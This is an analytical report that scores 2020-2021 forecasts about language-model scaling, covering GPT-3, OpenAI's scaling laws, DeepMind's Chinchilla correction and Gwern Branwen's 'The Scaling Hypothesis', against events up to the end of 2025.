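# How the scaling predictions made around GPT-3 turned out

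## GPT-3, the strong scaling hypothesis and how forecasts are scored here

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, described the language model GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. GPT-3 worked much like its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, but it was more than a hundred times larger and could do many tasks nobody had trained it to do. Some readers concluded that size was most of what artificial intelligence had lacked. In 2020 and 2021, a few of them predicted what still larger networks would do by the middle of the decade, and critics predicted what such networks would fail to do. This report scores all of those forecasts against events up to 31 December 2025.

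### Some basic terms

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A neural network computes these probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a computer runs the network over a huge body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody labels the text or specifies a task during this stage.

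The loss is the average error of these predictions. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the error on that token is −log *p*, which is zero if the network was certain of the right token and very large if it had all but ruled that token out. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a perplexity of 20.5 on a standard test text, which means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20.5 equally likely words. The previous best for a model not trained on that test was 35.8. These perplexities correspond to losses of about 3.0 nats for GPT-3 and about 3.6 for the previous best.

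Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. *GPT-3* (Dale, 2020) cites an estimate of $4.6 million for the computing in a single training run.

### What was new in GPT-3

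GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2 and about ten times as many as any earlier dense model (one that uses every parameter for every prediction). Its architecture was nearly the same as GPT-2's. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and used the same 300 billion tokens for all eight so that they could measure the effect of size.

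Before GPT-3, people usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of worked examples, often many more. GPT-3 could often do a task through few-shot learning instead, in which the examples go into the prompt and the model's parameters don't change. In a simple case from the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), the prompt lists the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania and ends with a question about the capital of Brazil, so the model only has to continue the pattern. GPT-3's prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues from July 2020, Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam, and few-shot learning to walking into a series of exams and doing fairly well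 on each after looking at the sample questions.

The gains were large but uneven. On TriviaQA, a quiz test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score beat every fine-tuned model that answered without looking up documents. On Natural Questions, which requires more detailed knowledge, GPT-3's score rose from 14.6% with no examples to 29.9% with several, still below the 36.6% of a much smaller fine-tuned model. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt included examples, though Brown and colleagues warn against treating that average as a rigorous measure. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the ability to learn from examples in the prompt was "mostly absent" in GPT-2.

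GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, with no separate training for few-shot learning. Brown and colleagues had reasoned that if a model absorbs many skills in its parameters, its ability to learn tasks from a prompt might also grow with scale, and they trained GPT-3 to test this. They leave open whether the model really learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it met in pretraining. nostalgebraist raised this question about the arithmetic tests, where the prompt held 50 solved sums, arguing that a system that can add should hardly need the fiftieth to work out that the task is addition. Most forecasts of the period concern what models would be able to do, so they can be scored whichever account is right.

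### Strong scaling, weak scaling and three separate claims

Gwern's essay named the two positions in this debate, and people still use those names. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once engineers have a scalable architecture, one that they can apply fairly uniformly to many kinds of problem, they need only train larger networks on more data. Increasingly sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that scale is necessary but that researchers must still find the right algorithms, piece by piece. Gwern attributed the weak version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which he said aimed to reproduce the mammalian brain module by module. He was writing as an outsider, and he added that he was unsure whether Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, shared the view.

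Both hypotheses predict very large models, so the existence of such models in 2025 cannot show which is right. The hypotheses differ in how much else had to be invented, and the line between a new algorithm and an engineering refinement is blurry. Gwern himself thought GPT-3's design was obsolete and expected better ones. Looking back in 2024, the researcher Andrej Karpathy described a more modest position in a passage that Willison reposted on his blog. He recalled that after the GPT-3 paper, better algorithms were "a bonus, not a necessity" for progress, though possibly not forever.

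A good deal of confusion comes from running together three claims:

- Prediction error keeps falling as models, data and compute grow.
- Useful abilities follow from the falling error.
- Scale alone is enough for general intelligence, meaning competence across roughly the range of things that people can do.

The claim about error had the best evidence in 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had found that loss falls as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase reduces loss by about the same percentage. The GPT-3 runs continued the trend over another hundredfold increase in compute, departing only slightly from the curve.

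Linking lower error to new abilities takes a further argument. Gwern argues, roughly, that a network first cuts its error by learning spelling and common words. The error that remains is harder to remove and numerically tiny. By his illustrative figures, a model that always chose the right pronoun for a named person would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. To remove this remaining error, the network has to get pronouns, physical causes and people's motives right, so a low enough loss requires something like understanding. I find no flaw in the logic as far as it goes, but it doesn't show when these abilities would appear.

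 Gwern conceded as much: he asked what abilities a further 30% cut in the loss would bring, and answered that he did not know.

nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty. He accepted that the loss fell smoothly, but when he went through the plots for individual tasks he found that on many of them GPT-3's few-shot scores had either flattened out by 175 billion parameters or jumped about too much to show a trend. Translation and a few other tasks looked more promising. If he was right, abilities could improve with scale on average while the average told a forecaster little about any one task.

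Going from a lower loss to general intelligence is a larger step still. Gwern noted that scaling could fail to produce general intelligence even if the loss kept falling, because the subtle abilities might need more text than exists, impossibly large models, or a different architecture. GPT-3 led him to discount these worries, but results from one model could not rule them out.

A record that ends in 2025 is mainly useful for testing the claim about abilities, because forecasters named specific tasks, scores and years for it. The record can also be used to test the claim about error where developers published their losses. It can't settle whether scale alone is enough, because someone who believes it is can blame any failure on the model being too small, and a success may be partly due to post-training. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as training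 it on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers.

### The reaction in 2020

Early readers of the GPT-3 paper disagreed about whether it contained any news. Within days of its release, nostalgebraist called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2"; a commenter replied that OpenAI had predicted gains from scale and had now confirmed the prediction. Public excitement came in July, when OpenAI let selected outsiders use the model. The programmer John Carmack wrote of "a slight shiver" at its ability to write code, and MIT Technology Review quoted him in an article headlined *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the hype was "way too much". In the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers saw "hints of general intelligence" but thought human-level AI was probably still decades away.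 Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, argued that the model had no idea what it was talking about, and Dale advised against using it wherever the truth of the output mattered. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reported more optimism at a workshop on large language models, where several participants expected scaling trends to continue well beyond GPT-3's size.

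### How the scoring works

A forecast qualifies if its author published it in 2020 or 2021, in words a reader can still check. Each qualifying forecast gets one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Early | The event came before the date or period that the forecaster named |
| On time | The event came at that date or within that period |
| Late | The event came afterwards, but no later than 31 December 2025 |
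| Not by the scoring date | The event had not happened by 31 December 2025 |
| Too vague to score | Reasonable readers could disagree about what would count as the event, or by when |

The verdict shows when the event happened, if it did, and doesn't by itself make anyone right or wrong. "Not by the scoring date" favours a critic who wrote that the event would not happen, but it doesn't count against a forecaster whose deadline is in 2030.

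Each verdict comes with two further judgements. The first is how surprising the claim was when its author made it. By the summer of 2020, it was safe to predict that a larger model would have a lower loss; nostalgebraist called that a simple extrapolation. It was less obvious a few months earlier, and Gwern admits that he had expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters. The second is whether the outcome came about in the way the forecaster predicted. Someone who predicted that pretraining a bigger network would be enough to reach a certain exam score deserves less credit if a smaller network reached it with a lot of post-training.

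Gwern's essay contains one forecast that cannot be scored and one that nearly can. He wrote that, depending on investment and compute growth, the 2020s should be interesting: "sigmoid or singularity?" Progress that either levelled off or ran away would fit this. Elsewhere he wrote that, judging by eye from the graphs, benchmarks like WinoGrande would fall by the time models reached ten trillion parameters. WinoGrande is a common-sense test in which a model decides which of two things a sentence refers to. This forecast includes a test and a model size but no year, and "fall" could mean several things. A more precise version would be: by 31 December 2025, a language model of at most ten trillion parameters, without fine-tuning, will match human accuracy on WinoGrande. Scoring even this version depends on developers disclosing model sizes, which is a reason to prefer forecasts that rest on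 a score and a date.

### Which forecasts survive

Selection bias is the main threat to any scoring of past forecasts. Suppose a hundred people each make one bold forecast with a one in ten chance of coming true. About ten will succeed, and if only those ten are quoted, later readers will think the whole group had remarkable foresight. The same thing happens with a single text when people remember only its most accurate prediction.

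There were also few usable forecasts. In a note of December 2020, Gwern complained that almost no researcher would go on record about which abilities models of one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have. Askell said she would be excited to see philosophers make such predictions. Many of the best-known texts of the period contain long arguments about understanding, meaning or hype but almost no dated claims. The people who did make forecasts are therefore an unusual sample, probably tilted towards those with strong views about scale.

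A more practical problem is that Gwern kept adding to his essay after the first version appeared in his May 2020 newsletter (Gwern, 2020, *May 2020 News*). One speculative passage, about far larger models that handle video and images as well as text, now has an editorial note from October 2025 that reads "Roughly, yes." Such a note helps readers find a success, but an author has less reason to go back and flag the misses. The remedy is to trace each sentence to a version from 2020 or 2021 and to score every dated claim in a text, including those that nobody quotes any more.

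## OpenAI's scaling laws as forecasts

The most exact forecasts of 2020 were the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in three papers that year. These were fitted formulas that give a model's loss as a function of its size, its training data or its training compute. Anyone could enter a larger value than the researchers had tried and get a prediction. The prediction was for an amount of compute rather than a year, so it could be checked once somebody trained a model with that much compute.

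OpenAI predicted that the loss would keep falling smoothly and advised developers to spend most of any new compute on larger models. The loss did keep falling, but the advice about size was wrong, and it influenced several of the largest models that came after GPT-3.

### The laws and where they had to break

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on web pages linked from Reddit, then measured each model's loss on pages they had held back. The results lay close to straight lines on logarithmic axes, as a power law does.

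| What limits the model | Fitted loss, in nats per token | Range of the experiments | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | 16% lower loss |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion | 20% lower loss |
| Compute (C), in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Eight orders of magnitude | 11% lower loss |

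Each law holds only while the other two quantities are plentiful. For example, a huge network with little text to learn from soon stops improving. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and the method of splitting text into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning. Size alone worked as a predictor largely because the shape of the network mattered surprisingly little. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss.

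Nine months later, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found similar curves for images, video, captioned pictures and computer-generated mathematics problems. Its formula adds a constant for the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can fully predict the next word or pixel. The researchers could not yet estimate this constant for language, even with GPT-3's results. The language law therefore stayed a pure power law, in which the loss falls towards zero, though they knew that this could not be right in the long run.

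Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their compute law would fail. If compute is allocated as they recommended, the amount of training text grows slowly as compute grows, and their data law limits how low the loss can go with a given amount of text. The loss predicted by the compute law falls faster than this limit, so it eventually drops below what the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They expected their laws to break down at that point or earlier. GPT-3's training used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is within a factor of three of their compute estimate.

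Brown and colleagues thought that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits regardless of the scaling curves, partly because the training objective gives unimportant tokens the same weight as important ones. They suggested adding human judgments, reinforcement learning and images.

### A worked example, with a correction of units

The GPT-3 runs gave a slightly different compute law:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

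C is again in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's training compute was 3,640, which gives a predicted loss of 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048), or about 1.73 nats per token. A hundred times as much compute gives about 1.39, and a thousand times as much gives about 1.24. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by a little over 10%, so halving it would take almost two million times as much compute.

Gwern derived the figure of 1.24 for a hypothetical GPT-4 with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, assuming the curve continued that far. This was a big assumption, because that much compute is about 360 times the level at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their own laws to fail.

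He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. He got 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, and the size law in the table also gives 2.30 nats for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Measured in nats, the loss fell from about 2.30 to about 1.73, or by about a quarter.

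The formula makes it implausible that the loss halved from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because that would require two million times as much compute. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so OpenAI would have to have trained GPT-2 on only about 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text that Kaplan's team used.

Even "a quarter" is a rough figure, because the 1.73 is a point on the fitted line and OpenAI tested GPT-3 on a broader mixture of text than the web pages it had used for GPT-2. On Penn Treebank, where GPT-3's perplexity was 20.5, the loss fell by about 16% between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

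Gwern asked what a further cut of about 30% would bring, and compared it with the supposed halving. In consistent units, the cut from 1.73 to 1.24 is 28%, slightly larger than the cut from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Correcting the slip therefore strengthens his case that a thousandfold increase in compute would be a big deal, provided that the curve held.

### The loss kept falling

GPT-4 was a harder test of the scaling laws than GPT-3, which had stayed close to the predicted trend. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained a series of smaller models with the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy, without using any partial results from the run.

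This is strong evidence, because the extrapolation covered at least four orders of magnitude and OpenAI made it before the result was known. But OpenAI was reporting its own success, and it published the prediction only afterwards. The curve also included a constant for the loss that can't be removed, as in the formula of Henighan and colleagues, so the test supports a smooth fall towards a floor, not the pure power law of early 2020. OpenAI also measured the loss on its internal computer code, so nobody can compare it with the 1.24 that Gwern had worked out for ordinary text.

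The verdict on OpenAI's claim that loss would keep falling smoothly is "on time", but the specific figure of 1.24 remains untested. The claim was fairly surprising when OpenAI first made it, because the largest model used to derive the laws had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that appeared after the scoring date, still describes the loss as falling by a few percent with each doubling of model or dataset size, but it restates the 2020 fits without testing them on newer models. The verdict is therefore based on GPT-3 and GPT-4, and doesn't establish whether the same curve continued through the largest models of 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

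### Why the advice on model size was wrong

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and not quite double the text.

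OpenAI followed this advice when it built GPT-3, and other developers did the same. Gopher, from DeepMind, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, were larger than GPT-3 but were trained on about the same amount of text or less.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
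| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The last row comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

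Their explanation of the earlier error starts with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually on a schedule, and the final loss is lowest if the schedule ends when the training text runs out. Kaplan's team used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all its models. To estimate how well a model would do with much less text, the team used its loss partway through the run, when the learning rate was still high. A model trained on a schedule of the right length would have done better, so these estimates made short training look worse than it is.

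Hoffmann and colleagues write only that this contributed to the wrong conclusion, but it probably did so by distorting results most at small compute budgets, where the best run uses little text. At those budgets, models that were too small and trained on too much text looked best. At larger budgets, the best run was closer to the full length of the schedule, so the distortion faded. The estimated best model size therefore started too low and ended about right, which made it seem to grow faster with compute than it really does.

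Kaplan's team had found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference to models trained to convergence, the point where the loss has almost stopped falling. The problem was in the losses they measured before that point.

The earlier experiments also relied heavily on small models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues, most of whose models had more than 500 million, found that the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly, so a line fitted to small models overestimates the best size at larger compute budgets. The bend suggests that even their own recommendations may favour models that are somewhat too large.

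They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size with four different schedule lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the size at which the loss was lowest.
- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

These gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of model size with compute, against Kaplan's 0.73. The reported uncertainty ranges are too narrow: the formula's range (0.454 to 0.455) and the first method's (0.488 to 0.502) do not overlap, although both estimate the same quantity. Still, these two estimates are much closer to each other than to 0.73. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data to re-examine the formula and its ranges.

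The fitted formula shows what GPT-3 was short of:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the estimated minimum loss, the next term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last is the loss added by having too little text. For GPT-3, the parameter term is about 0.06 nats and the text term is about 0.25. For Chinchilla, they are about 0.08 and 0.16. DeepMind fitted the formula to its own text, so these values are only a rough guide to GPT-3, but they suggest that too little text added about four times as much to its loss as too few parameters did.

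DeepMind's practical test was Chinchilla, a model trained with the same compute as Gopher but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied texts. Two other differences may have affected the comparison. DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters), and Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to include parts of the test. A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models using 10²¹ operations each, one of about the optimal size under Kaplan's law (4.74 billion parameters) and the other of about the optimal size under their own analysis (2.80 billion). The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

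"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", DeepMind's 2022 paper, estimated that a model as large as GPT-3 should be trained on around 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. For the compute OpenAI used, the best choice would have been roughly 50 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

On the five-verdict scale, the advice counts as "not by the scoring date", although "refuted in March 2022" describes it better. It had looked well supported in 2020. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with an exponent of about 0.7 for every kind of data they tried, and they considered this strong evidence that the amount of text should grow more slowly than model size. But several researchers worked on both papers, so the agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

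The correction also removes most of the reason for expecting a breakdown near 10,000 petaflop/s-days. Kaplan's team predicted one because their advice increased training text so slowly that the lowest loss possible with that text would fall only as about C^(−0.03), while the compute law predicted C^(−0.05). If text grows as the square root of compute, the data law lets the loss fall as about C^(−0.048), which nearly matches the compute law. This is only a rough check because it combines fits from different experiments, and the loss must still flatten as it approaches the floor. Henighan and colleagues had come close to seeing the problem when they studied the same contradiction and suggested that the balance between model size and data "may eventually change".

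### What the loss does not tell

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that a smooth fall in loss may hide abrupt changes in ability. They compared it with economic growth, where total output rises smoothly but doesn't show which technologies are behind the rise.

Within one narrow task, the loss can predict ability quite well once someone has measured how the two are related. In mathematics experiments by Henighan and colleagues, models of different sizes that had reached the same training loss did about equally well on problems harder than any they had trained on.

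The relation is much looser across tasks. The same researchers fine-tuned image-prediction models to recognise objects. Recognition kept improving with model size even when the prediction loss had almost stopped falling. Someone forecasting from the loss alone would have concluded that progress was nearly over.

Chinchilla and Gopher show how uneven the effect can be in language. Chinchilla's loss on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was only about 4% lower than Gopher's. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Chinchilla scored 43.6% without examples, against 29.5% for Gopher. On college mathematics questions it scored 32%, below Gopher's 37%. The two models produced nearly the same amount of toxic language when unprompted. A forecaster could not have predicted this pattern from the loss figures.

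Predicting downstream capabilities from scale was still an open problem four years after GPT-3, as the title of *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) indicates. The paper ends by calling for new tests whose results would scale more predictably. To convert a loss into a score on an existing test, a forecaster needs a second curve, fitted separately for that test. In 2020, the obvious source for such curves was GPT-3's own benchmark results.

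## Gwern Branwen's essay of 2020

A scaling law gives a model's loss but doesn't explain why a lower loss should make the model more capable. Gwern tried to explain this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* by asking what a network would have to learn to predict text as well as a person does. His technical claims about what would follow GPT-3 have held up fairly well, but he misjudged how companies would react. He doubted that GPT-3 would start a race and thought Google lacked the conviction to follow OpenAI, yet within two years both of Google's AI laboratories had trained models larger than GPT-3.

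### What a network must learn to predict text

Gwern describes training as a series of stages, measured in bits of loss per character. He based the numbers on small networks that predict one character at a time, and he means them only as illustrations.

| Loss, in bits per character | What the network has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every possible character code is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
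| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person doing the same task |

A short calculation reproduces Gwern's figure of under 0.02 bits for pronouns. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a network that has to guess between "he" and "she" loses one bit, or about 0.014 bits for each of the sentence's 73 characters. Gwern puts the loss at less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character for errors such as a person in a story dying and being alive again ten sentences later.

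He estimated that models were still more than 0.4 bits per character worse than people at predicting text. That gap accounted for everything they got wrong, such as whether ice cream melts or freezes in a freezer, what a dozen schemers at a dinner party want from each other, and where an essay's argument is heading. A model that closed the gap could, by definition, replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

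Gwern compares these small numbers with human decisions to explain why they might matter so much. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or climb stairs, and such routine actions make up most of life. People differ in how they handle rare choices, and a single bad one can put somebody in prison. A slight improvement in average decision quality could therefore be very valuable if it all came from better rare choices.

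The argument is weaker for a model that has closed only a little of the gap with human prediction. A model that predicted text as well as a person would have to reason, but a slightly lower loss may only mean that the model has memorised more names and dates.

### Why size should push a network off its shortcuts

Gwern then explains why larger networks would learn the general rule and not a simpler substitute. He calls neural networks "lazy", meaning that training finds superficial patterns and memorised fragments first because they are the easiest to represent.

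His clearest example is addition. A network can probably store tens of thousands of solved sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so memorising takes less space when the training text is small. GPT-3's training text contains far more sums than any network could store, and a memorised table would grow enormous and still fail on new sums. After enough examples, the simplest way to predict the sums well is to learn a method for adding, and the network may switch to it quite abruptly.

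He explains few-shot learning in the same way. The training text contains so many slightly different tasks that learning each one separately becomes harder than learning how to pick up a task from its context. In his account, GPT-2 was too small to learn this or had not trained for long enough.

Some evidence from video games supports Gwern's explanation. Programs trained on a few hundred levels of the game CoinRun learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. However, this shows the effect of more varied data, not of a larger network. Gwern presents the whole explanation as a suggestion and says that researchers still disagreed about why large networks generalise so well.

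A sceptical post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, restates the argument, which it credits to Gwern among others, but rejects its conclusion. It predicts that people will make wonderful things with larger models, but that the models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. It also predicts that text that sounds like abstract reasoning will become easier to get, but that "little will come of it". That last forecast now looks wrong, because by 2025 reasoning models were solving hard competition mathematics. But much of that ability came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so it doesn't show that Gwern was right about what text prediction alone would produce.

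### His own doubts

Gwern had not found the argument convincing before GPT-3. It reminded him of a magic trick, and of theoretical algorithms that solve every problem but need a computer larger than the universe. He worried about the supply of text, the size of the models and the architecture, and he also thought a network might go on absorbing facts forever "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition". This last doubt is the most serious, because the loss would keep falling and the scaling curves would show no sign of the problem.

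GPT-3's few-shot learning changed Branwen's mind. In a footnote, he roughly estimated that predicting text as well as people do would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. That would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, or about $1 billion in 2038 if costs kept falling at the recent rate. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, but it suggests that believing in scale didn't commit him to expecting human-level text prediction by 2025.

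Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that evidence can refute the claim that error falls as a power law, but not the claim that new abilities unexpectedly emerge as it falls, because the second claim doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. This is a fair criticism of Gwern's general argument. He challenged sceptics to name a "specific task" and a "specific number" that would change their minds, but he rarely gave either himself. The few claims in which he did are the ones worth scoring.

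### Which passages date from 2020

Gwern dated the essay 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI's paper appeared, but several passages contain clues that he wrote them later.

| Passage | Clue to its date |
|---|---|
| An arms race is unlikely | Mentions outsiders trying GPT-3, so mid-2020 or later |
| Google Brain and DeepMind lack a vision | "A quarter year on from GPT-3", so about the end of August 2020 |
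| No rival has come near GPT-3 | Dated 26 October 2020 |
| Appendix on whether models become agents | Discusses SayCan, a robot-control system from 2022 |
| "Roughly, yes", on large multimodal agents | Dated 19 October 2025 |

The appendix and the 2025 note were written too late to count as forecasts. The sentences about scale-ups and WinoGrande are undated. They are probably original, because they belong to the discussion of GPT-3 that began as a newsletter item and mention nothing later than 2020, but Gwern could have reworded them without leaving a trace.

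### Scaling up by 100 to 1,000 times

Gwern expected further scaling of "100–1000×", rather than just 10×. Training compute is the natural measure, because he used the same range for the training compute of a hypothetical GPT-4. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at more than 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. He didn't give a deadline, but the essay is about the 2020s, and if he meant that period, the prediction was on time.

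This was a bold claim in 2020. Five months after GPT-3, Gwern noted that nobody else had trained a dense model with more than 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. He was less accurate about how developers would use the compute. He imagined models with trillions of parameters and budgets of $10 million to $100 million, but after DeepMind's 2022 work, developers used much more of their compute to train on additional text.

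### Whether WinoGrande fell

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built WinoGrande in 2019 as a larger and harder version of an older test, the Winograd schemas. In a typical schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the program has to work out what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar alone doesn't settle the question, so the test was meant to require some knowledge of trophies and suitcases. Each WinoGrande problem has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%.

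| Who or what took the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 77.7% |
| Best fine-tuned model in mid-2020 | 84.6% |
| GPT-4 (2023), with examples in the prompt | 87.5% |
| People | 94.0% |

The GPT-3 paper gives the two scores from 2020 and the human score, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives the remaining one. Gwern's limit of ten trillion parameters is 57 times GPT-3's size. His word "fall" could mean at least three things:

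- A general model beats the best specialised model of 2020. GPT-4 did this in March 2023.
- A general model matches people without fine-tuning. GPT-4 closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-3 and people but was still 6.5 points short.
- The test stops being useful for comparing the best models. This had largely happened by 2025, when developers were mostly reporting harder tests.

The original sentence is too vague to score. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company can check it against Gwern's limit. The direction of the forecast was right, which was less obvious at the time than it looks now. *Predictions for GPT-N*, another attempt to extrapolate from GPT-3's graphs, didn't include WinoGrande among the tests that improved linearly with size, and concluded that about half the skills tested would probably not improve much in larger models.

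### Large multimodal models as the base of agents

In his most far-sighted passage, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people would soon be matter-of-factly discussing a scheme that seemed absurd in 2020. The scheme was to train a network 100 times larger on 100 times as much data, including video, photographs, scanned documents and robot recordings. The network would be the core of an agent that learned by reinforcement on thousands of tasks at once, such as coding.

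Gwern's later answer, "Roughly, yes", is reasonable for the overall design. By the end of 2025, the leading models could handle text and images, and developers trained them by reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks, with coding among the most important. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Gwern got several details wrong. He expected a network that reads text in both directions, but the leading language models still predicted tokens one at a time, from left to right. He also expected planning like that of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns how a game works and then searches through possible moves. Reasoning models instead wrote out their intermediate steps as text. There was also no public evidence of a dense network 100 times larger than GPT-3, although developers rarely disclosed the sizes of their best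 models.

Gwern's prediction is too vague to score formally, because he phrased it as a question and didn't define "soon". Taken literally, the question was whether people would discuss such systems, which is much easier than building them. As a guess about the direction of research, though, it was unusual and mostly right. It also gave reinforcement learning a large role, so its success is not evidence that pretraining alone would have been enough.

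### Google, DeepMind and the race that Gwern thought unlikely

Gwern wrote that Google had the hardware, money and people to build its own GPT-3 but lacked the belief in scaling. Of Google's two AI laboratories at the time, he thought Google Brain was too concerned with practical products, and that DeepMind's module-by-module approach would probably take another decade or two. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it had to bet on scale. Gwern wrote that its competitors were too set in their ways "to ever admit fault and try to overtake [OpenAI] until it's too late".

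He may well have been right about attitudes in 2020, but the forecast failed quickly. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his follow-up of May 2022, reports that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that both Google laboratories were prioritising scale. Facebook, whose laboratory Gwern had dismissed in the 2020 essay as "irrelevant and uninterested", was releasing a similar model to the public. "Too late" was also wrong, since Google's Gemini 3 was among the strongest models in the world at the end of 2025.

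The essay gave a good reason to expect this. Gwern quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Once scientists know a problem has a solution, other groups can find it independently within a few years. OpenAI had published its results, and Gwern thought the cost was trivial for a large company. If Google lacked only conviction, it was most likely to gain it from a rival's success.

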